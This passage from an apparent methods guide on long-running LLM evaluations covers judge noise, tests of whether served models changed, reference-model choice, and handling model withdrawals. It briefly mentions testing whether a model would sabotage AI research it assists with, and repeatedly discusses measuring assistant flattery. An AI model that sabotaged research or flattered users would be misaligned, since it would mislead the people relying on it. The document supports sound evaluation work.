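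Before that change, an evaluator using Fable 5 as a reference model could have stored answers from two models under one name. The risk was greatest in tests of how a model behaves when it helps with AI research, such as whether it would sabotage the work. A visible notice solves the problem only if the evaluator's software records the notice with the answer.

### How much a pinned judge varies

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answers even if nobody changes anything. To measure how often this happens, Ayyagari had four judges compare stored answers from ten models with those of a fixed baseline. Each judge made every comparison ten times at temperature 0, with its version fixed. The reversal rate is the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts on an item, averaged over all items. If a judge prefers answer A in nine of the ten runs, the verdicts differ in 9 of the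 45 pairs, so the rate for that item is 20%. If the runs split evenly, the rate is 56%.

| Judge | Reversal rate, Arena-Hard | Reversal rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Agreement between rankings from two runs (Kendall's tau, Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 0.92 |

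Most verdicts were the same in every run. Gemini's verdict varied between runs on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time. The reversals mostly cancelled out in the totals. No judge's overall verdict on whether a model beat the baseline changed, although Sonnet 4.5's verdicts produced a different top three in at least half of the pairs of runs.

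Changing the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 changed the ranking more than rerunning either of them did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.78 between the two versions. With ten models, about 5 of the 45 pairs swapped order, compared with about 2 between typical runs of the same judge. However, the two runs of a single judge that agreed least had a tau of 0.69, so a rerun can sometimes change the ranking as much as a new version does.

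Changing the judge's version matters much more for absolute scores. On MT-Bench, where judges score each answer out of ten, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same stored answers an average of 8.33 and Sonnet 4.6 gave them 7.64. Even if every score varied independently by a full point between runs, an average over 1,600 scores would move by only a few hundredths. So an evaluator who lets the judge's version change can expect a jump in absolute scores that repeat runs would not produce.

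Ayyagari's figures concern general answer quality. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, which could in principle have redirected their names to other versions, although the version reported by the server stayed constant. Ayyagari did not disable caching, which can return a saved verdict instead of a fresh one, so the true rates may be higher and Haiku may be less steady than it appeared.

Tamba's tests are closer to values because they concern verdicts on safety. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the reversals, but one or two of seven borderline answers still got different verdicts across identical runs, even when the settings forced the judge to choose the most likely next word every time. Because all seven answers were borderline, this share can't be used to estimate how often verdicts would change across a whole test. According to Tamba, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept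 a temperature setting. An evaluator who switches to one of them as judge can't reduce this noise in the usual way and has to rely on repeat runs.

The effect of the noise depends on the number of answers. For pass-or-fail verdicts, let *f* be the average reversal rate and *n* the number of answers. If the reversals are independent, the difference in pass rate between two runs of the same judge has a standard deviation of √(*f* / *n*). With a reversal rate of 5% and 200 answers, this is 1.6 percentage points, well below the sampling error of 5 points in the difference between two models with pass rates near 50%. Averaging *R* runs for each score divides the standard deviation due to the judge's noise by √*R*.

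Repeat runs help most when the question is about single answers, or when a small change would set off an alarm. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, with caching disabled. Even if a judge passes an answer in all five, the chance that it would fail the same answer next time could still be as high as about 45%. Repeat runs on one day also cannot reveal a lasting change in the judge. Rescoring an anchor set at intervals is meant to detect such changes.

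### Testing whether a served model still matches

An evaluator can also test directly whether a model name still refers to the same model as at the start of the series. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two collections of samples come from the same source.

1. Choose a set of prompts and collect about ten answers to each from the reference, with some randomness in the sampling.
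2. Later, collect as many answers from the served model, with the same prompts and settings.
3. Score the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word).
4. For each prompt, add the average similarity within the reference answers to the average similarity within the new answers, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two groups. Average the results over all prompts.
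5. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "new" at random among the answers to each prompt and recalculate. Repeat this many times.
6. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the two sources differ.

For example, suppose answers have four tokens, and two answers from the same group match at three positions on average. If the groups come from identical sources, answers from different groups also match at about three positions, and the result is about 3 + 3 − 2 × 3 = 0. If answers from different groups match at only one position on average, the result is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. The shuffling shows how large a result chance alone would produce.

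Gao and colleagues tried such a test on deliberately altered models, including ones changed by further training or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money). In the median case, it detected the alteration 77.4% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the weights Meta released.

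*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when smaller models had quantized weights, the test usually detected the change only about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate. It also found that different serving software can make the same weights produce answers different enough to fail the test. A provider could also make detection harder by substituting another model on only some requests, since most of the answers would still be genuine.

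Later methods use more information from each request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) relies on the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some services return on request. The same prompt can yield slightly different probabilities even when the model is unchanged, so the method compares them statistically over repeated requests. It detected changes as small as a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

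*API-TAIL* (2026) needs only one answer per ordinary prompt, but also a copy of the model the provider claims to serve. The evaluator uses that copy to calculate how likely each answer is, estimates the temperature at which the provider seems to be sampling, and counts the answers that are too unlikely at that temperature. The threshold allows for normal variation in settings and serving software, which caused the earlier test's false alarms. An older method, the rank-based uniformity test, also uses one answer per prompt but compares it with several that the evaluator generates locally.

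An outside evaluator has no copy of a closed model's weights, so neither *API-TAIL* nor the rank-based test will work. The 2024 test still works if the evaluator collected the reference answers on the day the series began. It then shows whether the service has changed since that day, but not whether it was serving the intended model at the start. Tracking probabilities works the same way if the service returns them.

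A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every month, has a 46% chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold, or a second test after each alarm, would reduce that chance. The choice of prompts matters more. Huang found a change in refusals on two veterinary dilemmas that a test built on general questions could easily have missed, so some prompts should come from the evaluation itself. A positive result shows only that the answers differ, and the evaluator still has to rescore them to learn whether honesty or flattery has changed.

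### Running the weights oneself

Evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

| | Open weights, self-hosted | Open weights, hosted by a provider | Closed snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the weights | Only the evaluator | The provider | The provider |
| Who controls the serving software | The evaluator | The provider | The provider |
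| How to check for a change | Compare checksums and rerun old prompts | Compare with a local copy of the weights | Compare with answers stored earlier |
| How long new prompts remain possible | As long as the evaluator keeps the files and suitable hardware | As long as the provider offers the model, and afterwards on one's own hardware | Until the provider withdraws it |

The middle column deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a model with public weights can differ between services. Roughly a third of the services that Gao and colleagues tested differed from the published weights. Those results date from 2024 and cover only Llama models, so the share may be different now. An evaluator with suitable hardware can easily check a service by running a local copy of the model, which gives the test a reliable baseline.

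Self-hosting does not guarantee identical answers either. Ayyagari lists several suspected causes of variation at temperature 0, including rounding differences that depend on how many requests the hardware processes together. Someone who controls the machine can keep that number constant and stay on the same hardware and software version, which should remove most of this variation. Upgrading the serving software halfway through a series could bring some of it back, so it calls for rerunning old prompts, as a change by a provider would.

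The main limitation of open-weight models is that they can't stand in for a closed model when the question is about that closed model. Someone who wants to know whether this year's Claude flatters users more than last year's needs access to last year's Claude. Anthropic can run its old weights itself, but outsiders have to rely on the hosted snapshot for as long as it is available. They can still run an open-weight judge themselves, so that nobody else can change the judge. A self-hosted judge may be less accurate than the best hosted one, but it is often worth using for a series meant to last several years, as long as it agrees well enough with human raters on the behaviour in question.

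## Scoring new models by preference against one old model

An evaluator can score each new model by having a fixed judge compare its answers with those of a frozen reference model. The new model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer, counting a tie as half a win. A model that performs as well as the reference scores 50%.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions for chat models, works this way. It randomizes which answer comes first, because judges tend to favour one position. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which shows the judge every pair in both orders. The judge gives one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other. The first version had 500 prompts, so evaluating a model took 1,000 judgments and cost about $25.

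The main advantage of using one reference model is that it requires fewer comparisons. Comparing every pair among *M* models takes *M*(*M* − 1)/2 comparisons per prompt, while comparing the others with one reference takes *M* − 1. For 22 models and 750 prompts, that is 173,250 comparisons against 15,750. The saving matters even more when models are added over time. A 23rd model needs 750 comparisons if it is compared only with the reference, or 16,500 if it is compared with every earlier model.

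### How a reference wears out

Two new models that have each met only the reference can still be placed on a common scale. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each model *i* a score *s*<sub>i</sub> and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*s*<sub>i</sub>) / (exp(*s*<sub>i</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>)).

Only the difference between two scores matters, so the reference can have a score of 0. A model that wins a share *w* of its comparisons with the reference then has a score of ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)). A win rate of 73% gives a score of about 1, 88% gives about 2 and 95% gives about 3. If each model has been compared only with the reference, the formula re-expresses the win rates and adds no evidence, but it does predict the results for pairs that were never compared. For example, a model with a score of 2 should beat a model with a score of 1 in about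 73% of comparisons.

The table shows how a half-unit gain from each version to the next looks with 500 prompts, depending on how far ahead of the reference the earlier version already was.

| Earlier version's lead | Earlier version's win rate | Newer version's win rate | Difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 81.8% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 92.4% | 2.3 |
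| 3 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.9 |

The gain is the same size in every row. With a lead of 0 nobody could miss it, and with a lead of 3 it could easily be chance. The standard error shrinks as the win rates approach 100%, but the difference between them shrinks faster. Making the gain as clear in the fourth row as in the first would take about 3,500 prompts instead of 500. (These figures treat the prompts as independent and give the models the same chance of winning on each, which real prompts don't.)

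### How two benchmarks chose and changed their references

The fourth row is close to what happened to AlpacaEval. Its first reference was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that GPT-4 beat in 95.3% of comparisons. On 3 January 2024, AlpacaEval switched its reference to GPT-4 Turbo to make the benchmark harder and keep it closer to the state of the art.

The new reference changed the scores greatly. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4 at 23.6% against it. Alpaca-7B, a small model from Stanford, fell from 26.5% to 2.6%. The change left more room for differences between strong models' scores, but put weak models' scores close together near the bottom of the scale.

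On the Bradley-Terry scale, changing the reference should shift every model's score by the same amount, so the gaps between models should stay the same. But when AlpacaEval changed its reference, the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca-7B shrank from 4.0 units to 2.4. The likely cause is the judge, which AlpacaEval replaced on the same day. The new judge reported how strongly it preferred an answer instead of just naming a winner, which may have pulled extreme win rates towards 50%. The Bradley-Terry formula could also fit poorly for models so far apart, and because the reference and the judge changed together, the published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Changing the judge can have an effect this large. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge and kept the same reference, Yi-34B-Chat's win rate rose from 23.1% to 46.6%.

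In March 2024 AlpacaEval changed its scoring again, because the length of an answer was affecting the result too much. Dubois and colleagues had compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to be more or less wordy. When asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of the time, and when asked to be concise, it won 22.9%. Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt, then sets the difference in length to zero. With the correction, the win rates ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Without one, a new model's score depends partly on the length of the reference's answers, and the model can gain or lose simply by writing more or less.

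The reference model has not changed. EvalScope's *AlpacaEval2.0*, part of the documentation for an evaluation toolkit, still lists GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, as the baseline.

When Arena-Hard's first version appeared in April 2024, its reference model, the March 2023 GPT-4, was already a year old, and three of the listed models scored above it. The best of them won 82.6% of the time, a lead of about 1.6 log-odds units, so stronger models could still score higher. Version 2.0 has 750 prompts, a third of them for creative writing, which the answers stored for version 0.1 don't cover.

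### Which models make good references

Both projects picked a well-known strong model as the reference, which turns out to be risky. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They took 22 models' answers to the Arena-Hard 2.0 prompts and had five open-weight judges compare every pair, making 866,250 comparisons in total. This gave them a full ranking from each judge. They then used each of the 22 models in turn as the only reference, ranked the models from those comparisons alone, and checked how well the result agreed with the full ranking.

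Agreement is highest when the reference model is of middling strength, and it falls as the reference gets stronger or weaker. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the reference gave a Kendall's tau of 0.957, with 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order. Using OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, gave a tau of 0.818, with 21 pairs in the wrong order. o3 was the worst reference under all five judges, measured against either the full ranking or the human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

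Suppose a judge compares each of 20 models with the reference on one prompt. If ten beat it and ten lose, the prompt separates each winner from each loser, which is 100 of the 190 pairs. If only one model wins, the prompt separates 19 pairs, and if they all lose, it separates none. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models get different verdicts against the reference. On average, 45.5% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61.1% with o3 Mini, the best reference on this measure. A narrow loss and a clear loss count as different verdicts, so some prompts were informative even though o3 beat every model on them. Even with o3 Mini, an average of nearly 40% of prompts did not help distinguish a pair of models.

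They also calculated how many prompts an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better than another, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The first column gives the better model's share of the informative prompts.

| Better model's share | Informative prompts needed | Total with the best reference | Total with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
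| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Whichever reference is used, 750 prompts are too few to detect the smallest difference. Even a test that also uses the size of each win needs about 930 with an average reference. Successive versions of one model often perform similarly, so the first row probably matters most for a series over time.

The paper's boldest claim is that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge. Agreement with the human ranking varied by 0.18 between the best and worst judges when they compared all pairs, and by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst references, depending on the judge. The paper's tables differ slightly on some of these figures, but not on the pattern. The comparison is a little unfair because the extremes of 22 references will tend to lie further apart than the extremes of five judges. Standard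 deviations are a fairer measure. They are between 0.04 and 0.07 for the references and about 0.07 for the judges, so the choice of reference seems to matter about as much as the choice of judge, but not more.

For a series over time, the weak end of the U matters more, because a fixed reference will end up there as new models improve. The evidence at that end is more mixed. In a smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, was the worst reference, with a tau of 0.600. On Arena-Hard, Llama 4 Maverick was a poor reference under DeepSeek-V3, which rated it among the weakest models, but a better than average one under two of the other judges. A reference probably has to fall far behind before it performs as badly as Falcon did.

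Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference cannot be static and has to follow the models under test. This conflicts with using a fixed baseline, but less than it seems to, because their experiment concerns ranking many models at one time. They also advise that when there is a natural model to compare with, an evaluator should use it and draw no conclusions about other pairs. For someone asking whether this year's assistant differs from last year's, last year's assistant is the natural choice, even if it is weak. But the same advice rules out using last year's model to tell this year's two candidates apart. With only three models, comparing all the pairs takes no more comparisons than comparing each model with an outside reference.

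### Preferences that run in a circle

Ranking models by their results against one reference assumes that if the judge prefers A to the reference and the reference to B, it will also prefer A to B. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on AlpacaEval with 20 models. They looked for prompts on which the judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

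With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was above 20% in both cases. Most of these inconsistencies involve a near-tie, such as A beating B and B beating C while A and C come out level. When the researchers stopped treating near-ties as ties, GPT-4 Turbo's rate fell to between 0.3% and 2.9%. Some inconsistencies arose because the judge favoured answers for their position, but others remained on prompts where the order made no difference.

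When Xu and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results over all prompts, no three models beat each other in a circle. When they judged each pair only once, in random order, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Showing the judge both orders is therefore worth the extra judgments.

A smaller inconsistency remained after averaging. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. A 4-point error is as large as many of the changes evaluators hope to detect between versions, so a comparison made through a third model should have a wider margin of error than a direct one.

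These errors add up in rankings. The researchers made 20 rankings, each with a different model as the reference, and only 20% of the models held the same position in all of them. On average, 61% of the models kept their position between any two rankings. These figures overstate the disagreement, since a model loses its exact position even when it only trades places with a close neighbour. But a claim such as "the new version moved up from fifth to fourth" may still depend on the reference.

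One proposed remedy is a tournament that compares every model with every other and calculates Bradley-Terry scores from all the results. With both methods corrected for length, the tournament raised Kendall's tau with the Chatbot Arena ranking to 0.86, from 0.82 with AlpacaEval's single reference. Another version needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model only with those closest to its current estimated score, about five models in a pool of 20. Both versions lose some of the simplicity that makes a single reference useful over time, because a model's score depends on which other models are in the pool. Last year's scores can shift when this year's models are added, unless the evaluator keeps the old pool fixed.

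### What carries over to values

All of this evidence is about the general quality of answers. AlpacaEval warns that it does not measure the risks a model could cause. The formulas still apply if an evaluator changes the judge's question from "which answer is better?" to "which answer is more honest?", but the win rate then means something narrower than it may appear to.

A win rate measures how often the judge prefers a model's answers, which reveals little about how much the value has changed. For example, suppose two new assistants are each compared with last year's on 100 prompts, by a judge that picks the less flattering reply. The first differs from last year's only in dropping one stray compliment from each of 80 replies. It wins 80 and ties 20, for a win rate of 90%, counting ties as half. The second differs only in no longer endorsing users' false beliefs in 10 replies. Its win rate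 is 55%, although most people would consider its change more important. Five-step verdicts help somewhat, but only if the scoring uses them. The Bradley-Terry scale doesn't help, because it is also based on how consistently the judge prefers one model.

A score of 50% can also hide a change. If the new model is more honest about medicine and less honest about politics, the two differences may cancel out. Splitting the win rate by topic would reveal this, but each figure would be based on fewer prompts.

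The question also needs to specify a direction, such as which answer refuses more. Asking which answer is "better" will mix the judge's own bias about refusals into the result, so it is safer to leave that evaluation to people.

It is less clear whether the reference wears out in the same way. General quality tends to rise from one release to the next, but Fan and colleagues found that scores on trust-related tests fell in nearly half the steps between generations. An old model might therefore still score about average on flattery long after it has fallen behind on everything else. But a judge asked about honesty may be swayed by how polished an answer is, in which case the reference would wear out on honesty too. None of these studies tested either possibility.

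When comparing models' values, the win rate works best alongside an absolute rate, such as the share of answers that flatter the user at all. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) rates instruction-following in absolute terms, scoring each answer on several dimensions instead of asking only which of two is better.

### When to add a newer reference

A workable rule is to add a second reference once a new model's win rate against the first one goes above 90% or below 10%. This threshold comes from the same arithmetic as the first table. With 500 prompts, a further change of half a unit is about two standard errors at a 91% win rate, and it becomes hard to detect above that. An evaluator with 200 prompts should add the second reference at about 76%, and one with 1,000 can wait until about 96%. Someone who needs to detect smaller changes should add it sooner. For a series about honesty or flattery,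 the rule applies to the win rate on that question, and the win rate for general quality can be ignored.

The newest fully tested release is usually a good choice for the second reference. The advice to avoid the strongest model is for ranking models that already exist, but in a series, later models will probably catch up with the new reference and pass it. GPT-4 Turbo ranked above every other listed model in AlpacaEval's early 2024 results, and later that year Xu and colleagues recorded GPT-4o at 51.3% against it and Yi-Large at 57.5%.

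A small trial can help in choosing a reference model for ranking several models at once. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated each reference's share of informative prompts from only ten prompts and a handful of models, and the estimates correlated at 0.87 or better with the shares from the full set. They also recommend publishing that share with the results, which would let readers see how much evidence supports a ranking.

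The evaluator should add the new reference while the old one still runs, so that both can answer the same prompts, and should keep the same judge during the overlap. The old reference stays in the report. A 97% win rate against it no longer distinguishes this year's model from last year's, but it still shows how the newest model compares with the one that began the series.

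## Keeping a series going when the reference model is withdrawn

The provider will usually withdraw the reference model before a multi-year comparison ends. Evaluators can prepare for this, though they sometimes get only weeks of warning.

### How long hosted models last

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly served their main models for between one and three years. The March 2023 GPT-4 had one of the longest runs, at just over three years. Google Cloud gives lifetimes of 12 to 16 months for the Gemini 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 models. Anthropic tentatively says in *Model deprecations* that it won't retire its newest models until at least a year after release, and it retired Claude Opus 4.1 after exactly a year. Some recent models have been withdrawn much sooner. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October, with no earlier warning in its release notes.

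OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialized versions, but previews may get only two weeks. It reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice.

The table lists withdrawals, in late 2026 and early 2027, of models used as references or judges. Each model's age is counted from its release date or the date in its snapshot's name.

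| Model | Announced | Withdrawal date | Age in months | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Sept 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 | They go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 | They go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 | They fail |
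| o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 20 | They fail |
| GPT-4o (August and November 2024 snapshots) | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 and 26 | They fail |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 | They fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 15 | They fail |

Two of Ayyagari's four judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have withdrawal dates one day apart. The GPT-4o snapshot that Liu used as a judge follows in January. Anthropic has not yet announced a retirement date for the oldest of the five Opus versions in Guo's study, but may retire it as early as 5 February 2027. With 60 days' notice, the announcement could come in early December.

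OpenAI seems to keep the shutdown dates it sets. In June 2026, it listed 15 models for shutdown on 23 July, and by August it had recorded all of them as shut down that day. The next batch, due on 23 October, included the June 2023 GPT-4 that Chen and colleagues tested. By mid-November it had dropped off OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests the company kept that date too. The notice period is less dependable. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, but the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots in the table got three.

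Google's dates have moved much more. In August 2025, Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* gave 17 June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026, Google Cloud moved the date to 16 October. On 18 September, Google wrote that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. Just over six weeks later, it announced that it would retire 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 1 December, with 29 days' notice.

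Access can also end earlier for some people than for others. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a developer posting as c-endo reported getting an error from 2.5 Pro while Google still listed it as available. Google replied that it was limiting the model to people who had used it before. Under that rule, an evaluator who had already used the model could continue a series whose results a newcomer could not check.

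### Requests that fail and requests that go elsewhere

Anthropic's own API returns an error for requests to a retired Claude model. This protects a series because nobody can mistake an error for an answer. But the evaluator's software can undo this protection if it tries another model when it encounters a problem. In *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, a developer's logs from June 2026 show a program switching to the next model after one reply was cut off.

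Google now often redirects requests for a withdrawn model to a newer one. Requests for gemini-3-pro-preview have gone to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview since March 2026, and requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to 3.8 Flash since October. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, lists the same arrangement for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash from 1 December. TecAdmin (2026) found this plan on Google's page in mid-November.

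Suppose an evaluator uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reference and tests on 2 December whether Gemini 3.8 Flash flatters users more. The evaluator's program sends the same prompts to both model names, but 3.8 Flash answers both sets, so the evaluator reports that nothing has changed. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* defined a shutdown as turning the model off completely, so an evaluator who relied on it would have expected requests for 2.5 Pro to return an error.

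Some rerouted requests may still fail, because the newer models no longer accept certain settings, including those that control randomness. Users can also notice the change on their bill, since Google charges the newer model's rates. Neither sign is reliable, because the old and new models may accept the same requests at the same price per token. According to Releasebot, this is true of Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and Google will send Argon requests to Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's general release.

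The ChatGPT app works in a similar way. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from the app in early 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations and custom assistants to newer models (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Anyone who tested one of those assistants before and after the move would have tested two different models.

An evaluator can guard against all of this by having the program stop if the server reports a different model version or none at all. Deleting the withdrawn model's name from the program on the day of withdrawal also helps. If the server never reports a version, comparing new answers with stored ones may still reveal the substitution.

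### Instruments that researchers have lost

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Codex models, which write computer code, on 23 March. This gave researchers three days to collect any missing answers. OpenAI also lists a shutdown date of 4 January 2024 for one of the models, code-davinci-002, so some users probably kept access for longer.

A later shutdown disabled the judge for TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans with questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The judge was a version of GPT-3, hosted by OpenAI, that they had trained to label answers as true or false. It matched human labels in 90% to 96% of cases. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that every model made with its original fine-tuning service, which let customers train their own versions of its models, would stop working on 4 January 2024. The announcement did not name TruthfulQA,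 but the judge was trained in 2021 and the replacement service opened only in 2023, so the judge must have been made with the original.

Lin and colleagues had published their training examples, so others could train a substitute. A substitute trained on davinci-002, one of the replacements OpenAI suggested for the old models, would have lasted until October 2026 at most, when OpenAI was due to remove it too. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers cannot start new training jobs through OpenAI's self-service system. An open-weight substitute avoids this problem, but its scores are still not the original judge's.

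Google's Perspective API rates how toxic a text is. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues showed in 2023 that Google had retrained it without announcing each update, so scores from different dates were not comparable. When they rescored the models in HELM, a large public benchmark, with the current version, the models' ranking changed. Researchers who had copied older toxicity scores into their papers may therefore have credited a new model with an improvement that came from a change in the scorer. They can fix this by rescoring the stored texts, but only until Google closes the service, which it has said it will do after 2026.

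Claude Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, the month of its release, because of a government order that no retirement schedule could have covered. The US government ordered Anthropic not to distribute certain advanced models to foreign users without a licence. Techzine reported that Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 from public availability and halted the rollout of a related model, Mythos 5. Some organizations in a closed security programme kept an earlier version of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost the access it had been offered. By November, Anthropic listed Fable 5 as active again. During the suspension, an evaluator who had put off collecting Fable 5's reference answers would have had none to compare other models against.

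### Running the old and the new reference together

The evaluator needs to choose a successor to the first reference model in a series before that model is withdrawn. An overlap run, which tests both models while both are still available, shows how they differ.

1. Collect the reference model's answers, including the spare ones, as soon as it is available.
2. Check the provider's notices every week. OpenAI includes a shutdown date in the model information that a program can request, so this check can be automatic.
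3. Choose the successor when it comes out, without waiting for the old model's retirement notice.
4. Give both models the same prompts over the same days, and have the same judge score both sets of answers with the same instructions.
5. Repeat a few hundred of the earliest prompts on the old model to check that it still behaves as it did at the start.
6. Save the full record of both runs.

The third step matters most with Google's models. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on 2 September 2026 and replaced 3.7 Flash on 8 October. Both were available for five weeks, but anyone who waited for the notice had no time to run them side by side.

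Evaluators should also avoid replacing the reference and the judge together. AlpacaEval changed both just one day before OpenAI shut down the old reference, text-davinci-003. OpenAI had announced that shutdown six months earlier, which left plenty of time to change one thing at a time. (An overlap run for judges follows the same principle but raises problems of its own.)

If the retirement notice comes too late, the old model may still be available another way. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set their own retirement dates for Claude models, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Because a model with the same name can behave differently on different services, the evaluator should first repeat some old prompts through the new route. Developers' promises to keep old weights help only if outsiders can send those models new prompts.

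### Linking the two series

In this example, A is the first reference model, B is its successor and C is this year's model. If the prompts and the judge have stayed the same, the evaluator can subtract A's stored score from C's and needs no link. The evaluator needs the link when the test includes new prompts that A never answered. In that case, the evaluator has compared B with A on the old prompts and with C on the new ones.

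Suppose the first comparison shows that B flatters users 4 percentage points more often than A, and the second shows that C does so 3 points more often than B. Each difference has a standard error of 1.5 points. The linked estimate is

(B − A) + (C − B) = 4 + 3 = 7 points.

If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the sum is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. An approximate 95% range for the change from A to C is therefore 2.8 to 11.2 points.

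With *k* links of equal precision, the standard error is 1.5 × √*k*.

| Links | Standard error | Smallest change that reaches two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 4 | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 9 | 4.5 points | 9.0 points |

How much the noise matters depends on whether the changes between versions add up or cancel. If each version flatters users 3 points more than the last, the total after nine links is 27 points, which is easy to detect. If the changes mostly cancel, as many did in Fan and colleagues' tests, a real net change of 5 points would be too small to distinguish from the noise.

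Larger overlap runs reduce the error. For rates near 50%, keeping the total error at 1.5 points takes about 2,200 answers from each model for a single comparison, about 4,400 per link for a chain of two links, and about 8,900 per link for a chain of four.

The errors in the two differences are independent only if B is measured separately for each. If both differences used the same scores for B, any error in those scores would cancel when the differences are added. The standard error would then be 1.5 points, as in a direct comparison, provided the scores for all three models are equally precise.

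Errors in the same direction in every link are worse than random ones because they add up without cancelling. If a judge overrates the honesty of the newer model's answers by half a point in each link because they are better written, the bias reaches 4.5 points after nine links, and collecting more answers would not shrink it.

Linking also assumes that B stayed the same between the two comparisons. If the provider changed B and its flattery rate rose by 2 points, C − B and the estimate for C − A will both be 2 points too low. Neither comparison alone would reveal the change, but the evaluator can detect it by repeating some of the first comparison's prompts on B during the second.

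Changing the prompts may cause more trouble. Suppose the old prompts were about essays and the new ones are about medical advice. B flattered users 4 points more than A on essays, but it might have flattered them 2 points less than A on medical advice. Then the true change from A to C on medical advice would be 1 point, while the linked change would be 7. Nobody can check this, because A is no longer available to answer the medical prompts. Keeping a good share of the old prompts in every round limits the problem, and the evaluator can report the linked change for those prompts alone.

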